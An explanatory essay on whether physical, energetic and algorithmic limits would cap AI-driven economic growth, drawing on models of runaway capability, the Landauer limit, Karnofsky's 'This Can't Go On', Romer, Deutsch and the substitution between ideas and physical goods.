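In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and so expects growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Past data can't settle this disagreement, because no earlier technology could do research. But most tasks in a modern economy involve physical objects, so even very fast software progress would take time to show up in total output.

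### How a physical ceiling enters the model

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when physical limits would rule out a runaway. They start from a system whose capability I grows at a rate of at least

rate of improvement = a × I^p

If p is more than 1, capability becomes infinite within a time of

I₀^(1−p) ÷ (a × (p − 1))

where I₀ is the starting level. For a system that starts at 1 with a = 0.5 a year and p = 1.5, this is four years. With p = 1 it would have grown only 7.4-fold by then, and with p = 0.5 only fourfold. (A return to research of 2, as in the top row of the table of doublings, corresponds to p = 1.5.)

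Power, cooling, memory and communication all limit how fast a real machine can improve. A data centre that uses 1 gigawatt at room temperature can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. If each further unit of capability required at least a fixed number of erasures, capability could grow at most linearly. More generally, capability can't become infinite in a finite time if its growth rate never exceeds a fixed multiple of its current level. Jafari and colleagues suggest that operators could deliberately impose such limits, for example by capping a data centre's power.

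This argument is useful for ruling out infinite improvement, but few people who worry about runaway AI expect that. A thousandfold or millionfold improvement would be enough to matter, and the Landauer limit does little to prevent one because conventional chips are still so far from it.

Algorithms also have limits, and some are much closer. Sorting a thousand items by comparing them in pairs takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, needs at most 8,977, so a better algorithm could reduce the worst case by only about 5%. No one has proved a similar minimum for research, driving or most other tasks people want AI to do, so nobody knows how many more times the efficiency of algorithms for those tasks could double.

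A ceiling need not weaken the loop until very late. Suppose the return to research is 2, the first doubling takes about six months and efficiency can rise at most a thousandfold. If progress slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling researchers have used up,

growth rate = starting rate × √efficiency × (1 − efficiency ÷ 1,000)

with efficiency starting at 1. The growth rate keeps rising until efficiency is a third of the maximum, after about 20 months. It is then 12 times the starting rate, and more than eight of the ten possible doublings have already happened. Someone who watched the rate of progress for signs of a limit would see it accelerate for most of the way.

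Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that people who appeal to physical limits have not shown convincingly how much growth those limits would allow in the whole economy. They put the odds of explosive growth this century, together with widespread automation, at about even. They define explosive growth as output rising more than 30% above any earlier year's level.

If energy use rose by 30% a year along with economic output, it would reach 1,200 terawatts, enough to warm the Earth noticeably, in about 16 years. It would take more than a century to match the Sun's power output. Physical limits therefore can't stop explosive growth from starting, and might not end it before 2100 if industry could move into space quickly enough. On Earth alone, output could keep growing at that rate for more than a few decades only if each joule produced far more value.

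### Could value keep growing without more matter or energy?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On* that even ordinary growth of 2% a year can't last another 8,200 years. By then, it would have multiplied output by about 3 × 10^70. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

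The speed of light makes the problem worse, because a civilisation could reach fewer than a billion stars in that time. Slower growth only postpones this, since at 0.2% a year output would still reach the same level in about 81,000 years.

The usual reply is that value need not depend on the amount of matter or energy used. The economist Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize for his work on ideas and growth, stressed that people become richer mainly by finding better ways to arrange the materials they already have. Any number of people can use the same design at once, so a single discovery can improve the whole economy. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that knowledge can grow without limit and that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they know how.

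Recent progress in algorithms illustrates Romer's point, since a 700-fold gain in seven years required no new law of physics. Karnofsky's comparison with atoms shows that output per atom would have to become extraordinarily high, but given such gains, it does not prove that this can't happen.

To test that reply, suppose energy use stays constant, energy costs 5% of today's world output, and its price stays the same while the economy grows by 2% a year. After 1,000 years, income per person would be 400 million times higher, and a person with an average income could buy the world's entire energy supply for a year. In practice, many people would want more energy than they had, so its price would rise until it again took a substantial share of their income. Tom Murphy has used this kind of argument against endless growth, as well as the one about waste heat.

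Whether fixed energy and materials stop growth depends on how easily ideas can replace physical things. If ideas and physical things each initially make up half the economy and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, unlimited ideas would at most double output. With an elasticity of 2, output would have no such ceiling, and physical goods would take a shrinking share of spending. Such easy substitution may be plausible for entertainment or mathematics, but it is much less so for food, and a mind that runs on a computer needs energy for every thought.

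The huge number of possible designs is another argument for endless growth, but no civilisation could process enough information to examine them all. A design with n parts, each of which the designer can include or leave out, has 2^n versions. With 400 such choices, which fit into 50 bytes, there are about 2.6 × 10^120 versions. This is nearly twice the 1.35 × 10^120 bits that Krauss and Starkman think any civilisation could ever process, so there would be too many to examine even if each took only one bit of processing. A trillion times as much computing would allow for only 40 more choices.

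Good methods can find an answer without examining every possibility. There are more than 10^2,500 ways to order a thousand items, yet merge sort finds the right one in under 9,000 comparisons. So a vast number of possible designs doesn't mean that useful ones are impossible to find, or that they can keep getting better. The thousand items have only one correct order, and once a computer has found it, no other arrangement is an improvement.

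If total computation is finite, so is the number of discoveries anyone can make. Value could then keep rising without limit only if individual discoveries became more and more valuable. Historical evidence suggests the opposite, since economists have found that steady progress in fields from farming to computer chips takes ever more research effort. A civilisation that had used up its energy supply could not provide that effort.

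Running out of additional effort would not stop discovery at once. In the model used for the table of doublings, a constant amount of research raises efficiency in proportion to t^r, where t is the time since it began, so

growth rate = r ÷ t

This growth rate has the same form as that of the territory behind a frontier moving at constant speed, which is 3 ÷ t, where t is time. With a return to research of 1, technology would still be improving after 10,000 years, but by only 0.01% a year, and it would take another 10,000 years to double. Knowledge could therefore grow as long as there was energy left for computation, as Deutsch hopes, without the economy growing exponentially.
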